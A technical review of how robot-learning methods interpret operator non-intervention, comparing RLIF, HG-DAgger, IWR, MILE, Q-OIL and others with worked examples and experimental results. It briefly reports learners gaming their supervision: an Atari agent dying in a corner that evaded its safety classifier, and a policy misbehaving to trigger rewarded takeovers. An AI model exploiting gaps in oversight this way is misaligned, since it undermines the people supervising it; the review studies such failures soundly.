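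These conditions suited implicit approval well, since each run lasted at most five seconds, the operator was an expert user, and there was only one robot to watch. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes RLIF as confined to simulation or simple real-world tasks. The paper's own system went back to a task reward, which is 10 for completing the job and −0.05 for every other step, so an uninterrupted step carries a small penalty until the robot finishes.

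The most recent test was less favorable to RLIF, which failed to learn within the allotted interaction. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise six learning methods on two simulated manipulation tasks, for 48 runs in total. One reason for the failure may be that people tend to step in after progress stalls, as they did in the pilot, while the value-based operator reacts to a single poor action. The result is weaker evidence against the takeover penalty itself, because a method that trains on the task reward and stores the human's corrections also failed with the same amount of interaction. Teegavarapu and colleagues were also comparing RLIF with their own method.

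### What related methods do with uninterrupted steps

Other methods penalize what led to a takeover but treat the remaining steps differently.

| Method | At a takeover | On an uninterrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| RLIF | −1 on the step before | reward of 0, the maximum |
| Human intervention RL | penalty for the blocked action | ordinary task reward, plus a "not blocked" label for a classifier |
| Proxy value propagation | +1 for the human's action, −1 for the policy's | no label, but a score inferred from the next state |
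| Predictive preference learning | human's action preferred, now and in predicted states | nothing |

Human intervention RL is the oldest of these methods. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched a program learn Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect. The program received a penalty for each blocked action and the game's own reward for every other action. The person was supposed to let merely poor play continue, so not blocking an action meant only that it wasn't catastrophic, and the game's score determined how good it was.

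Non-intervention counted as approval again in the training of a classifier, the Blocker, which learned from about 4.5 hours of these decisions and then replaced the human. It prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level, an early version failed after 16 million frames because the program had found a corner of the screen where it could die for extra points without triggering a block. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels. After retraining, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Evidently, a few wrong labels can do a lot of damage when a learner is searching for behavior that gets past its supervisor.

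They also tested the penalty without the block. After the human left, the program still lost points for catastrophes but could carry them out, and it never stopped causing them. In Pong, the program repeatedly forgot what it had learned about actions it no longer tried. RLIF may be less vulnerable to this because it stores past takeovers, which the Pong program did not do.

Proxy value propagation dates from 2023. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) state outright that a lack of intervention indicates alignment with human preferences, and they assume the human is always attentive. Their method assigns a score of +1 to the human's action and −1 to the action it overrides. Uninterrupted steps have no label or reward, so temporal-difference learning fills in their scores from the best action in the next state.

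Taken literally, this rule oddly gives the off-center grip in the shelf example a positive score. The best action at step 81 is the operator's, which scores +1, so step 80 scores +0.95 and the grip about +0.204. RLIF gave the same grip −0.215. Peng and colleagues saw an extreme form of this problem in a preliminary experiment that rewarded takeovers with +1, where the policy learned to misbehave so that the human would always take control. Teegavarapu and colleagues found a similar problem when they added a bonus to human-controlled steps, and they stopped it with a second action-value function that excludes the bonus.

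The −1 labels may counteract much of this, since a neural network extends them to similar actions in nearby states. In a driving simulator with real human supervisors, proxy value propagation had an 86 percent success rate, but only 22 percent without temporal-difference learning. In a second simulator, leaving out the uninterrupted steps cut success from 73 to 33 percent. Peng and colleagues appear to have run each reduced version only once. The second result shows that uninterrupted steps are useful, but not that they are useful as approval, because they also teach the network how the car moves.

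In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), every ten steps, or about once a second, the operator sees where the policy's current action would lead and takes over if the predicted path looks bad. The method then assumes that the operator would prefer the same correction in the current state and in the next L predicted states. In the shelf example, with L = 4, the method would label the regrip as preferred over the policy's command at step 81 and in four predicted states that the arm never reached. The grip at step 50 would be unaffected. Uninterrupted steps do not enter the training loss, so the method does leave them neutral.

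A short horizon L covers too few risky states, and a long one applies the correction where it no longer fits. The best value in the driving simulator was 4. After 10,000 training steps with real human supervisors, the policy succeeded in 76 percent of tests, compared with 46 percent for proxy value propagation and 1 percent for EIL. The operator was in control for 2,900 of those steps, compared with 4,900 with proxy value propagation and 6,900 with EIL. Cai and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and they assume that the operator always knows and demonstrates the best correction. Their guarantee is relative to the operator's performance, so it does not ensure that the policy will surpass the operator, which was the original attraction of penalizing takeovers.

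## Weighing non-intervention with a model of the operator

EIL and RLIF treat an uninterrupted step the same way no matter who is supervising. Methods with an operator model estimate how likely a particular supervisor is to leave the robot alone when its behavior is good and when it is bad. The more the first probability exceeds the second, the stronger the evidence that the supervisor approved of an uninterrupted step. If the two are equal, non-intervention is not evidence either way, and if the second is larger, it is evidence of disapproval.

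### Trainers who reward and trainers who punish

Many dog trainers give treats for good behavior and ignore mistakes, so when one of them does nothing, the dog has probably done something wrong. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) presents a learning method that builds in this inference, for virtual agents that people train with rewards and punishments. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) gives a longer account with more user studies.

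In their model, the trainer first judges whether an action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. If the action seemed correct, the trainer gives a reward or, with probability μ⁺, does nothing. If it seemed incorrect, the trainer gives a punishment or, with probability μ⁻, does nothing. The chance of no feedback is therefore

$$P(\text{none}\mid\text{correct}) = (1-\epsilon)\mu^+ + \epsilon\mu^-$$

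$$P(\text{none}\mid\text{incorrect}) = \epsilon\mu^+ + (1-\epsilon)\mu^-$$

The table shows this calculation for three kinds of trainer with ε = 0.05. The last column uses a prior probability of 0.5 that the action was correct.

| Trainer | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | No feedback if correct | No feedback if incorrect | Chance the action was correct, given no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 14% | 86% | 14% |
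| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Loftin and colleagues' first algorithm, SABL, needs μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. Their second, I-SABL, infers them during training. Where explicit feedback has already made the right action clear, I-SABL can compare how often the trainer responded to right and wrong actions. It then uses those rates to interpret cases without feedback.

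In the user studies, people trained a cartoon dog to chase rats that approached from 12 points around the screen. The researchers recruited some of the volunteers through dog-training groups. I-SABL learned a fully correct policy in 50 percent of sessions, compared with 23 percent for a version of SABL that ignored missing feedback.

In a simulated grid world, making a wrong assumption about the trainer was worse than making none. A learner that expected punishments from a reward-focused trainer failed to find the right policy in most runs, because it counted every mistake the trainer ignored as a success. A learner that expected rewards from a punishment-focused trainer also failed in most runs. A learner that ignored missing feedback did learn, but slowly.

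A robot operator who can only take over can punish but not reward, so the operator is either punishment-focused or inactive. Only 9 of the 227 volunteer sessions fell into those two groups, so people seldom teach this way when they can also give rewards. The lack of rewards also makes the operator's habits harder to infer. I-SABL learned from a simulated punishment-focused trainer in the grid world, but it only had to consider three possible strategies and 192 possible policies, and the trainer still rewarded about one correct action in ten.

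Loftin and colleagues couldn't tell how often trainers misjudged the actions they didn't respond to, so they estimated the error rate ε from explicit feedback alone. The estimate was 0.085 among the volunteers. Some trainers also changed their habits partway through. One let mistakes go at first because the dog was new to the task, then punished them later, so a lack of response meant different things at different times.

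### Doing nothing as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a more general account. They treat human feedback as a choice from a set of options, often an unstated one, and each option corresponds to something the robot would do. With an off switch, the person can press it or do nothing. Pressing it means that the robot stays where it is for the rest of the run, and doing nothing means that it finishes the trajectory it was on. Their model gives the probability of doing nothing as

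$$P(\text{nothing}) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi_R)}}{e^{\beta r(\xi_R)} + e^{\beta r(\xi_{\text{stop}})}}$$

where $r$ is the reward the person has in mind, $\xi_R$ is the robot's trajectory and $\xi_{\text{stop}}$ is the trajectory cut short. The constant β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

In the shelf example, pressing the switch at step 60 would leave the arm frozen with a tilted carton in its gripper. If carrying on is worth 1 point more than freezing and β is 2, the operator does nothing 88 percent of the time, even though the grip is bad. Inaction is evidence that carrying on was better than stopping, which is a low standard. If the operator could also regrip the carton, inaction would be stronger evidence in the robot's favor, because the operator would have had a better alternative.

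Jeon and colleagues warn that inferring from a set of options nobody has observed is risky, because the set may be wrong. An operator who is looking at another robot has only one option, which is to do nothing. That option has a probability of 1 whatever the reward is, so the robot should learn nothing from it.

Jeon and colleagues also simulated a small world where a person could either switch the robot off or correct its path. The choice between the two can itself be informative, but assuming that it is deliberate can be a related mistake. When the simulated person chose at random, a learner that made this assumption formed badly distorted beliefs about the reward. Jeon and colleagues concluded that it is safer to drop the assumption for people who choose poorly. They mention that a person may also weigh their own effort, but they leave effort out of the formula.

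### MILE's model of a takeover

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) includes that effort in a model of when people take over from a robot. Its example is a household robot moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is likely to step in because they expect the robot to hit the jar and because broken glass is a bad outcome. If the jar is plastic, the person is less likely to step in, even if they expect the same collision.

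At each step, the operator in the model does the following:

1. The operator has in mind the action they would take themselves, $\bar a_h$.
2. They predict what the robot will do. Korkmaz and Bıyık call the source of this prediction the operator's mental model of the robot, written $\hat\pi$. The operator has to rely on it because a robot can't realistically present every action for inspection before carrying it out.
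3. They compare the value of their own action with the value they expect from the robot's, and are likely to take over if the gap is larger than the takeover cost, c.

The probability of a takeover is

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid \bar a_h, s) = \Phi\Bigl(Q(s,\bar a_h) - \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}\bigl[Q(s,a')\bigr] - c\Bigr)$$

Higher values of Q are better. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and using it to turn a score into a probability is called a probit model. A score of 0 gives 50 percent, 1 gives 84 percent and −1 gives 16 percent. When there is no takeover, the log doesn't contain $\bar a_h$, so MILE averages over all the actions the operator might have had in mind.

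Suppose the operator's action is worth 10 points, the robot's expected action is worth 8, and a takeover costs 1. The score is 10 − 8 − 1 = 1, so the operator takes over 84 percent of the time. If awkward controls raise the cost to 3, the score is −1 and the chance of a takeover drops to 16 percent. The chance is also 16 percent if the cost is 1 but the operator expects the robot to do the job as well as they would.

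In the shelf example, step 50 is weaker evidence of approval under this model than under EIL. The operator decides before the gripper closes, so not taking over suggests only that they expected an adequate grip. From step 51 the carton is visibly tilting, and the operator decides again at every step. If they have an 84 percent chance of taking over at each step, 30 steps without a takeover are almost impossible. MILE treats the cost as fixed, so training has to account for those steps by narrowing the estimated gap. As a result, 30 steps in which the operator was slow to react can still be wrongly counted as approval.

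### Training the policy and the mental model together

The robot knows neither Q nor the operator's policy, $\pi_h$. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the operator picks actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The difference between two values then equals the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities, and Q drops out:

$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_h}\Bigl[\Phi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi}[\ln\pi_h(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_h(a'\mid s)]-c\bigr)\Bigr]$$

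MILE puts the robot's own policy in place of $\pi_h$, so a policy that explains the operator's takeovers well should also act as the operator would. A second neural network represents the mental model. For robot arms, training minimizes the equally weighted sum of two losses:

- The timing loss compares the predicted probability of a takeover with what the operator did at every step. It adjusts both networks.
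- The action loss raises the probability of the operator's recorded corrections. It adjusts only the policy.

After training, only the policy is needed.

An uninterrupted step affects training through the timing loss, −ln(1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of a takeover. The loss is 1.84 if P was 84 percent but only 0.17 if P was 16 percent, which leaves little to learn from the step. Training can lower a high loss by making the policy favor the actions that the operator expected from the robot, which treats the non-intervention as approval. It can also change the mental model so that the operator seems to have expected better actions. The non-intervention is then attributed to the operator's optimism, and the robot's behavior gets no credit.

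The mental model's initial training helps distinguish between these explanations. In the real-robot experiment, participants watched three runs of the initial policy, and the researchers trained the first version of the mental model on the same runs.

Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand for each task, along with a spread σ that divides the score before Φ is applied. Both constants depend on the scale of the policy's log-probabilities, and they were chosen to give smooth takeover probabilities. On the real arm, c was 70 and σ was 100. An operator who expected the robot to match their own action exactly would then take over with probability Φ(−0.7), or 24 percent, at every step. If the steps were independent, that operator would have a 94 percent chance of taking over within ten steps, so c looks more like a tuning constant than the effort that makes a satisfied person hold back.

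### What the MILE experiments tested

The simulated tasks were landing a spacecraft and using a robot arm to open a drawer, press a button and insert a peg. MILE started from a poor policy and trained on one batch of supervised runs, 15 for each arm task. The other methods trained until they had received as many interventions as MILE. They included HG-DAgger, RLIF, and two methods that copy both human and robot actions but weight them differently, IWR and Sirius. MILE succeeded most often on the drawer and button tasks and tied for first on the other two. When it instead trained for 20 rounds of one run each on the drawer and peg tasks, within ten rounds it matched the expert that supplied the corrections, and it then did better.

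The simulated operators followed MILE's own takeover model. An expert policy replaced the human's policy, a network trained on 100 runs of the poor policy served as the mental model, and the researchers tuned c to keep interventions below 30 percent of the data. The results are good evidence that uninterrupted steps help when the operator model is right, but they can't show whether that model is accurate for real people. Loftin and colleagues' results with simulated trainers have the same limitation.

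A real person then supervised a small robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box. The initial policy had trained on 120 human demonstrations but couldn't complete the task. MILE reached 80 percent success after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation methods barely improved. Twelve supervised runs is very little data for such a precise task, though the 120 demonstrations also contributed.

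The last experiment tested the operator model more directly. Ten people aged 20 to 28 supervised the same arm and could take over whenever they liked. They intervened about 30 to 40 percent of the time, so a rule that always predicts "no takeover" would be right about 60 to 70 percent of the time. MILE's model predicted takeovers better than both that rule and a neural network trained on earlier rounds. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

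This supports the model as a predictor of takeovers. But the participants rated whole policies, not individual uninterrupted steps, so the study doesn't show how many of those steps they found acceptable. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot recovers, and that it assumes the operator has an accurate idea of the robot's policy. The value gap is also less clear-cut in practice, since the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections in the pilot by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

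### How often an uninterrupted step is bad

Even without a full operator model, three numbers are enough to calculate how common false approvals are. Let e be the share of the robot's steps that are unacceptable, p the chance that an unacceptable step leads to a takeover, and f the chance that an acceptable step leads to a needless one. A bad step passes without a takeover with probability e(1 − p), and a good step with probability (1 − e)(1 − f). By Bayes' rule,

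$$P(\text{bad}\mid\text{no takeover}) = \frac{e(1-p)}{e(1-p)+(1-e)(1-f)}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 steps with f = 0.02.

| Error rate e | Chance p that an error draws a takeover | Bad steps that pass | Good steps that pass | False approvals among uninterrupted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 10 of 100 | 882 of 900 | 1.1% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 50 of 100 | 882 of 900 | 5.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 of 10 | about 970 of 990 | 0.5% |

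The operator in the last row is no more vigilant than the one in the second and still lets half of all errors pass as approved. The labels are cleaner only because the robot makes fewer mistakes. A developer who checked a random sample of approved steps would find 99.5 percent of them acceptable and could easily conclude supervision was working well.

Takeovers also become less reliable as evidence of error as the robot improves. In the first row, 90 takeovers respond to errors and 18 are needless. In the last row, 5 respond to errors and about 20 are needless, so only about a fifth of the takeovers indicate a real error.

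By the formula, non-intervention is also evidence of approval only if the operator is more likely to interrupt bad behavior than good (p > f). The share of bad steps among the uninterrupted ones is then lower than e. If p equals f, the uninterrupted steps are no better than the interrupted ones, as with Luo and colleagues' random operator.

Estimating p is the difficult part because the log doesn't mark the errors that nobody caught. The estimate also depends on whether we count faults or steps. The shelf operator eventually responded to the bad grip, so p is 1 if we count the whole fault, but p is below 1 if we count steps because the operator let 31 bad ones pass.

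Uninterrupted steps count as separate evidence only if the operator judges each one independently. With e = 0.10, p = 0.5 and f = 0.02, the chance that the behavior is bad is 5.4 percent after one step without a takeover. It falls to 0.4 percent after five such steps if the operator's judgments are independent. But if the operator looked away for all five steps, the last four add no evidence.

### Different operators, the same log

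Ideally, an operator model would infer from the log why the operator didn't intervene. Often it can't, because several explanations predict the same takeovers. Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when different parameter values fit every possible set of data equally well.

The next table adds two things to MILE's formula. The first is tolerance, a shortfall that the operator doesn't mind, which is added to the cost. The second is how often the operator looks at the robot, which is only 19 percent of the time for the distracted operator. For all four operators, their own action is worth 10 points.

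| Operator | Expected value of robot's action | Tolerance | Takeover cost | Chance of takeover | Chance if takeovers cost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 8 | 0 | 3 | 16% | 98% |
| Tolerant | 8 | 2 | 1 | 16% | 50% |
| Trusting | 10 | 0 | 1 | 16% | 50% |
| Distracted | 8 | 0 | 1 | 16% | 18% |

In this situation the four operators produce the same log on average, but a robot should learn different things from them. The tolerant operator accepts the action. The reluctant operator objects to it but finds taking over too much trouble. The trusting operator expects the robot to do better than it may actually do, and the distracted operator usually has no opinion.

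Logs from more varied situations would help somewhat. For example, they could help distinguish a distracted operator, who misses even gross errors, from a reluctant one, who catches them. But that requires knowing which errors were gross, and MILE has to estimate the values of actions from the same supervised runs. Cost and tolerance are even harder to separate. They enter the formula only as a sum, so no amount of logging under the same conditions can distinguish them.

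The last column shows what an experiment could add. If a better interface made takeovers effortless, the reluctant operator would intervene almost every time, while the distracted operator would intervene hardly more often than before. The tolerant and trusting operators would still behave alike, so the experimenter would have to ask them what they expected the robot to do.

MILE sets the cost of intervening by hand, so the weight it gives to non-intervention depends on an assumption, and a wrong value can cause large errors. Suppose the true cost is 3 but the model uses 1, and the model is judging whether the robot's expected action is as good as the operator's or 2 points worse. With the true cost, one uninterrupted step multiplies the odds that the action is as good by about 1.2. With the assumed cost, it multiplies them by 5.3. After ten uninterrupted steps, treated as independent, the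 odds have grown by a factor of about 6 with the true cost and about 18 million with the assumed cost. The model would be almost certain that the robot's behavior was fine, even though the evidence only weakly supports that conclusion.

The delay before an expert intervenes is also unknown. To account for it, Zhu and colleagues learn a cost function from where and when the expert intervenes, together with limited information from the expert about how late the interventions were. They then use this function to steer the policy away from states likely to trigger a takeover. In simulation, their method outperformed methods that ignore the delay.

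## Setting non-intervention aside and judging by corrections or outcomes

In an operator model such as MILE's, the meaning of an uninterrupted step depends on numbers that nobody has measured, such as how burdensome a takeover is for the operator. Many robot learning methods avoid this problem by not interpreting the operator's inaction. They learn from what a person did during a takeover or from whether the robot finished the job, both of which a log can record.

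These methods can discard the uninterrupted steps, imitate them at a reduced weight, or score them by results.

### Discarding the policy's steps

HG-DAgger discards them. Kelly and colleagues add a step to the training data only if the expert had control:

$$\mathcal{D}_i = \{(o_t, \pi_H(x_t)) : g(x_t) = 1\}$$

In the shelf example, this drops steps 1 to 80, so the off-center grip at step 50 never gets a label of any kind.

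Kelly and colleagues still estimate where acceptable behavior ends, using the takeovers alone. Their policy is an ensemble of neural networks, and they measure doubt by the spread of the networks' outputs. The software records the doubt at every takeover, and the average over the last quarter of takeovers becomes a threshold. In simulated driving, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per meter when it started in states above the threshold as when it started below it. The threshold will miss faults on which the networks agree, though. If they all produced the same off-center grip, for example, the measured doubt would be low.

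Discarding the uninterrupted steps also leaves little training data once the policy is good. In the last of five training rounds, Kelly and colleagues collected fewer expert labels than planned because the policy could already avoid unsafe situations. Discarding these steps also removes the record of smooth, normal operation, and Spencer and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's weaving on the small car to this loss.

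### Imitating the policy's steps at a lower weight

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that a policy trained without the steps it took itself can change a lot between training rounds and then make new mistakes where nobody has corrected it. Their method, intervention weighted regression (IWR), keeps those steps in the training data so that the new policy stays close to the old one.

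IWR stores the operator's steps and the policy's steps separately and draws equal numbers from each. It then minimizes

$$\lVert \pi_\theta(s_I) - a_I \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\theta(s_R) - a_R \rVert^2$$

where $(s_I, a_I)$ comes from a takeover and $(s_R, a_R)$ from an uninterrupted stretch. The shelf run has 80 policy steps and 20 operator steps, so each operator step counts four times as much as each policy step.

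The second term trains the policy to repeat what it did before, including the off-center grip. Mandlekar and colleagues describe this as regularization, which limits how far training can move the policy, and they don't claim that the steps were good. But limiting change looks the same here as approving the steps, because both reward the policy for repeating its own actions. If no correction covers the grip, IWR will tend to preserve it.

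Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on a simulated robot arm. The operators watched the arm through a web browser and steered it by moving a smartphone. One operator supervised a task in which the arm threaded a rod through a ring, and three supervised a task in which it put a pod into a coffee machine. Training began with 30 demonstrations per operator, then continued with three rounds of supervised runs.

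Each method had its own supervised runs, so a difference in success could come from the operators' data rather than the method. The researchers therefore also trained every method on the data from the HG-DAgger runs. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Method | Policy's own steps | Threading, method's own data | Threading, HG-DAgger's data | Coffee, HG-DAgger's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
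| HG-DAgger | discarded | 75.3 | 75.3 | 69.6 |
| IWR without balancing | same weight as the operator's | 74.7 | 80.0 | not tested |
| IWR | half of each batch | 87.3 | 87.3 | 85.6 |

On the same data, IWR outperformed HG-DAgger by 12 percentage points on threading and 16 on coffee. The figures use the best checkpoint from each training run, which inflates every method's score, but the differences are still good evidence that HG-DAgger discards something useful. The uninterrupted steps could help simply by keeping the policy in situations for which it has corrections, so the differences don't show that the operators approved of those steps.

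*Robot Learning on the Job* (2022) presents Sirius, a system for robots that continue to learn after deployment. Sirius uses weighted behavior cloning, with less weight on uninterrupted steps than on corrections, and almost none on the steps just before a takeover, on the assumption that those steps led to the problem that prompted it.

With a 15-step window, steps 66 to 80 of the shelf run would have almost no weight in training. The grip at step 50 would keep the weight of an ordinary step, so Sirius would miss it just as EIL did. An overlong window does less damage in Sirius than in EIL, because Sirius only loses some good examples, while EIL labels them bad.

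### Scoring steps by what followed

Reinforcement learning on the task reward doesn't need to imitate the uninterrupted steps or decide in advance which ones were good. HIL-SERL, from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), works this way. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which uses HIL-SERL as a baseline, describes it as combining demonstrations and online interventions in replay buffers (stores of experience) like RLIF's. The policy's own steps go into the buffers too.

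Teegavarapu and colleagues built their real-robot setup on HIL-SERL, using a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for a takeover. An uninterrupted step gets a high value only if success tends to follow it, and the discount makes that value higher when success comes sooner.

Suppose a centered grip at step 50 would have put the carton on the shelf by step 90. With a discount of 0.99, its score is $0.99^{40}$, or about 0.669. The off-center grip led to success at step 100, which is worth $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.605. But temporal-difference learning scores the grip by what the policy would do next, so the operator's rescue counts only to the extent that the policy can repeat it. Until the policy can do so, the off-center grip scores below 0.605.

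A task reward gives the algorithm little to learn from early in training, when success is rare. HIL-SERL, which uses a task reward, failed to learn within the allotted interaction when four people supervised it, as did RLIF.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, used a learned value function in *π*0.6* (2025). The policy is a vision-language-action model, which produces motions from camera images and a written instruction. Its training method, RECAP, estimates each action's advantage, meaning whether the action led to better progress than expected. RECAP reduces this estimate to a binary label and gives it to the policy as an extra input.

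*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes an adapted version of RECAP. Each step before the end of a run subtracts 1 point, and a failed run gets a further penalty. The value of a state is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left, as long as the run usually succeeds. The method compares the value at one step with what happened over the next 30 steps. It labels the top 30 percent of steps by this comparison "positive" and the rest "negative", but always labels a human's steps "positive". The policy trains with both labels and is given the positive one when it runs.

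Under this rule, most uninterrupted steps get a negative label even though nobody objected to them. In the shelf example, suppose the value function expects a normal run to finish at step 90. At step 50 it predicts 40 more steps. Thirty steps later the carton is tilted and the run needs another 20, so the advantage is

$$-30 - 20 + 40 = -10$$

A good reach at step 10 leads to a normal state at step 40, which gives −30 − 50 + 80 = 0. The method can therefore identify the bad grip without assuming anything about the operator's attention or reaction time.

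It doesn't locate the error exactly. The 30 steps after step 45 also contain the bad grip, so the harmless reach at step 45 gets the same −10. The operator's rescue also turned a possible failure, with its large penalty, into a delay of 10 steps. A value function trained only on rescued cartons will therefore underestimate how bad a tilted carton is for a robot on its own.

### What a success label approves

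A simpler way to use outcomes is to imitate every step of every successful run. This discards failed runs but counts any poor steps in successful runs as good.

Suppose a robot shelves 100 cartons without supervision, and each run takes 100 steps. It grips 60 cartons squarely and shelves 57 of them. It grips the other 40 off-center and shelves 24, with the carton tilting for 30 steps after the grip. The training set consists of the 81 successful runs, and 24 of them contain 31 poor steps each, counting the grip and the tilting. Labeling by success therefore marks 744 poor steps as good, or about 9 percent of the data.

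The selection still reduces off-center grips from 40 percent of all runs to about 30 percent of the successful ones, and a policy that copies those runs faithfully will grip off-center at the same rate. Each round multiplies the odds of a bad habit by its success rate divided by the success rate of the good habit, which here is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. After three rounds, the robot would still grip about 14 percent of cartons off-center.

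If an operator rescued every carton that was about to fall, both kinds of run would succeed equally often. The ratio would be 1, so the habit would never fade. The same is true of poor behavior that doesn't affect the recorded outcome, such as scuffing the packaging.

### Learning from 96 robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience* used corrections first and outcomes afterwards. In the first stage, operators supervised several robots with a version of HG-DAgger. The system stored each successful episode whole and marked which actions came from a person, but it used only some of the human's actions as training targets:

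- A training sample was a chunk of 30 actions, or about one second, and a person had to have supplied all of them.
- The software skipped the first few possible starting points after each takeover, because people may hesitate or move the controls abruptly when they take over.
- In each batch, it ignored samples on which the policy's error was unusually large. The researchers acknowledge that a large error doesn't prove the human's action was wrong.

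A correction shorter than one second therefore contributed nothing unless it lasted until the end of the episode. The uninterrupted steps contributed no training targets, as in the original HG-DAgger.

Across five tasks, this stage raised the average success rate from 36.3 to 81.0 percent. Adding robots did not always help. Success on a stool-assembly task was 80.0 percent with eight robots but 63.3 percent with 16. The researchers suggest that one reason may be the operators' limited capacity to monitor and intervene.

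In the second stage, the operators stopped making corrections. They reset the scene and marked each episode as a success or a failure. The policy took its training targets only from the successful autonomous episodes, although autonomous data had been useless in the first stage. Approval now depended on an episode's outcome rather than on the absence of intervention.

The researchers supplemented the success label with observations from failed episodes. When an episode failed, their software took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and searched the successful episodes for similar moments. The researchers then trained the policy more often on the matching moments. They never trained it to imitate actions from failed episodes.

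The average success rate rose to 97.3 percent on two robots that had supplied no training data. On a phone-packaging task with 96 robots, it rose from 79.2 to 98.3 percent. People operating the robots remotely and the adapted version of RECAP each succeeded in 75.0 percent of attempts. The comparison is weak evidence about which method makes better use of the same data, because RECAP had one round of training on about 1,400 packaging episodes, while a single 96-robot run collected 9,834.

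An experiment with 16 robots is more informative about the success label. The full method reached 86.7 percent on phone packaging. When the researchers turned off the search and sampled all successful episodes equally, the result was 64.2 percent, below the 79.2 percent the policy started with. This drop is consistent with successful episodes containing many steps that aren't worth copying. The task's evaluation rules, for example, let a robot miss a grasp twice in a row and still succeed. But the drop may also be due to a lack of variety in the data, since even the full method fell to 50.8 percent with only four robots.

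### A bonus for takeovers

Corrections aren't always good evidence either. In the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, which mainly concerned when people take over, about 30 percent of takeovers left the robot farther from its goal. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, therefore treats a correction as a hint about what to try and uses the task reward to evaluate it.

Q-OIL adds a small bonus, b, to the reward for every step under the operator's control. Uninterrupted steps get only the task reward.

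To keep the bonus from reaching the behavior that caused the takeover, Q-OIL trains two action-value functions, or critics:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a) \leftarrow r + b + \gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Here b is zero on uninterrupted steps. The policy learns to choose actions with a high $Q_{\text{opt}}$, and a small extra term makes it imitate the corrections. Both critics take the value of the next step from $Q_{\text{task}}$, which never includes a bonus, so a bonus on one step doesn't raise the values of earlier steps.

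The table shows how much this matters in the shelf example. It uses the published settings b = 0.025 and γ = 0.99 and assumes that the policy learns to repeat the operator's 20-step rescue. The last column is for a single critic that includes the bonus.

| Grip at step 50 | Score with two critics | Score with one critic |
|---|---|---|
| Centered, carton shelved at step 90 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Off-center, carton rescued and shelved at step 100 | 0.605 | 0.938 |

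With one critic, the bad grip scores higher than the good one because it leads to 20 bonuses. In a small grid world, Teegavarapu and colleagues saw the bonus spread to every visited state, and the policy got stuck before reaching the goal. In simulated manipulation tasks, the one-critic version got worse as they raised the bonus, while Q-OIL's success was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

They expect the bonus to lose influence as takeovers become rarer. This will happen gradually, because old takeovers stay in the store of experience.

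Four people supervised six methods in simulation, and Q-OIL had the highest success rate. One person then supervised a real arm on three tasks: putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than those of the other methods, with almost 30 percent less human effort.

The most useful comparison is with BC+RL, which is Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero. Both methods fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on two tasks for a pair of robot arms.

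| Task | Method | Full task success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | BC+RL | 0% of 30 trials | 25.2% |
| Same | Q-OIL | 50% of 30 trials | 18.1% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | BC+RL | 30% of 10 trials | 23.8% |
| Same | Q-OIL | 70% of 10 trials | 10.7% |

The backpack result is strong evidence that the trained policies differed, though it doesn't show how much repeated training runs would vary. Ten trials are too few to put much weight on the coffee result.

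Q-OIL's advantage also depends on how well the operator steers. With simulated operators that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly, and HG-DAgger was competitive. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest operators, which completed the tasks 42 to 58 percent of the time.

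## Whether an operator who waits approves, tolerates or is late

HG-DAgger and Q-OIL don't depend on why an operator let the robot carry on, but EIL, RLIF and MILE do, because they train on uninterrupted steps, treating them as evidence of what the operator thought.

At step 60 of the shelf run, the carton is tilting and the operator hasn't touched the controls. The policy should repeat the motion if the operator approves of it, look for something better if the operator tolerates it because it isn't worth a takeover, and avoid it if the operator already objects but is late to act.

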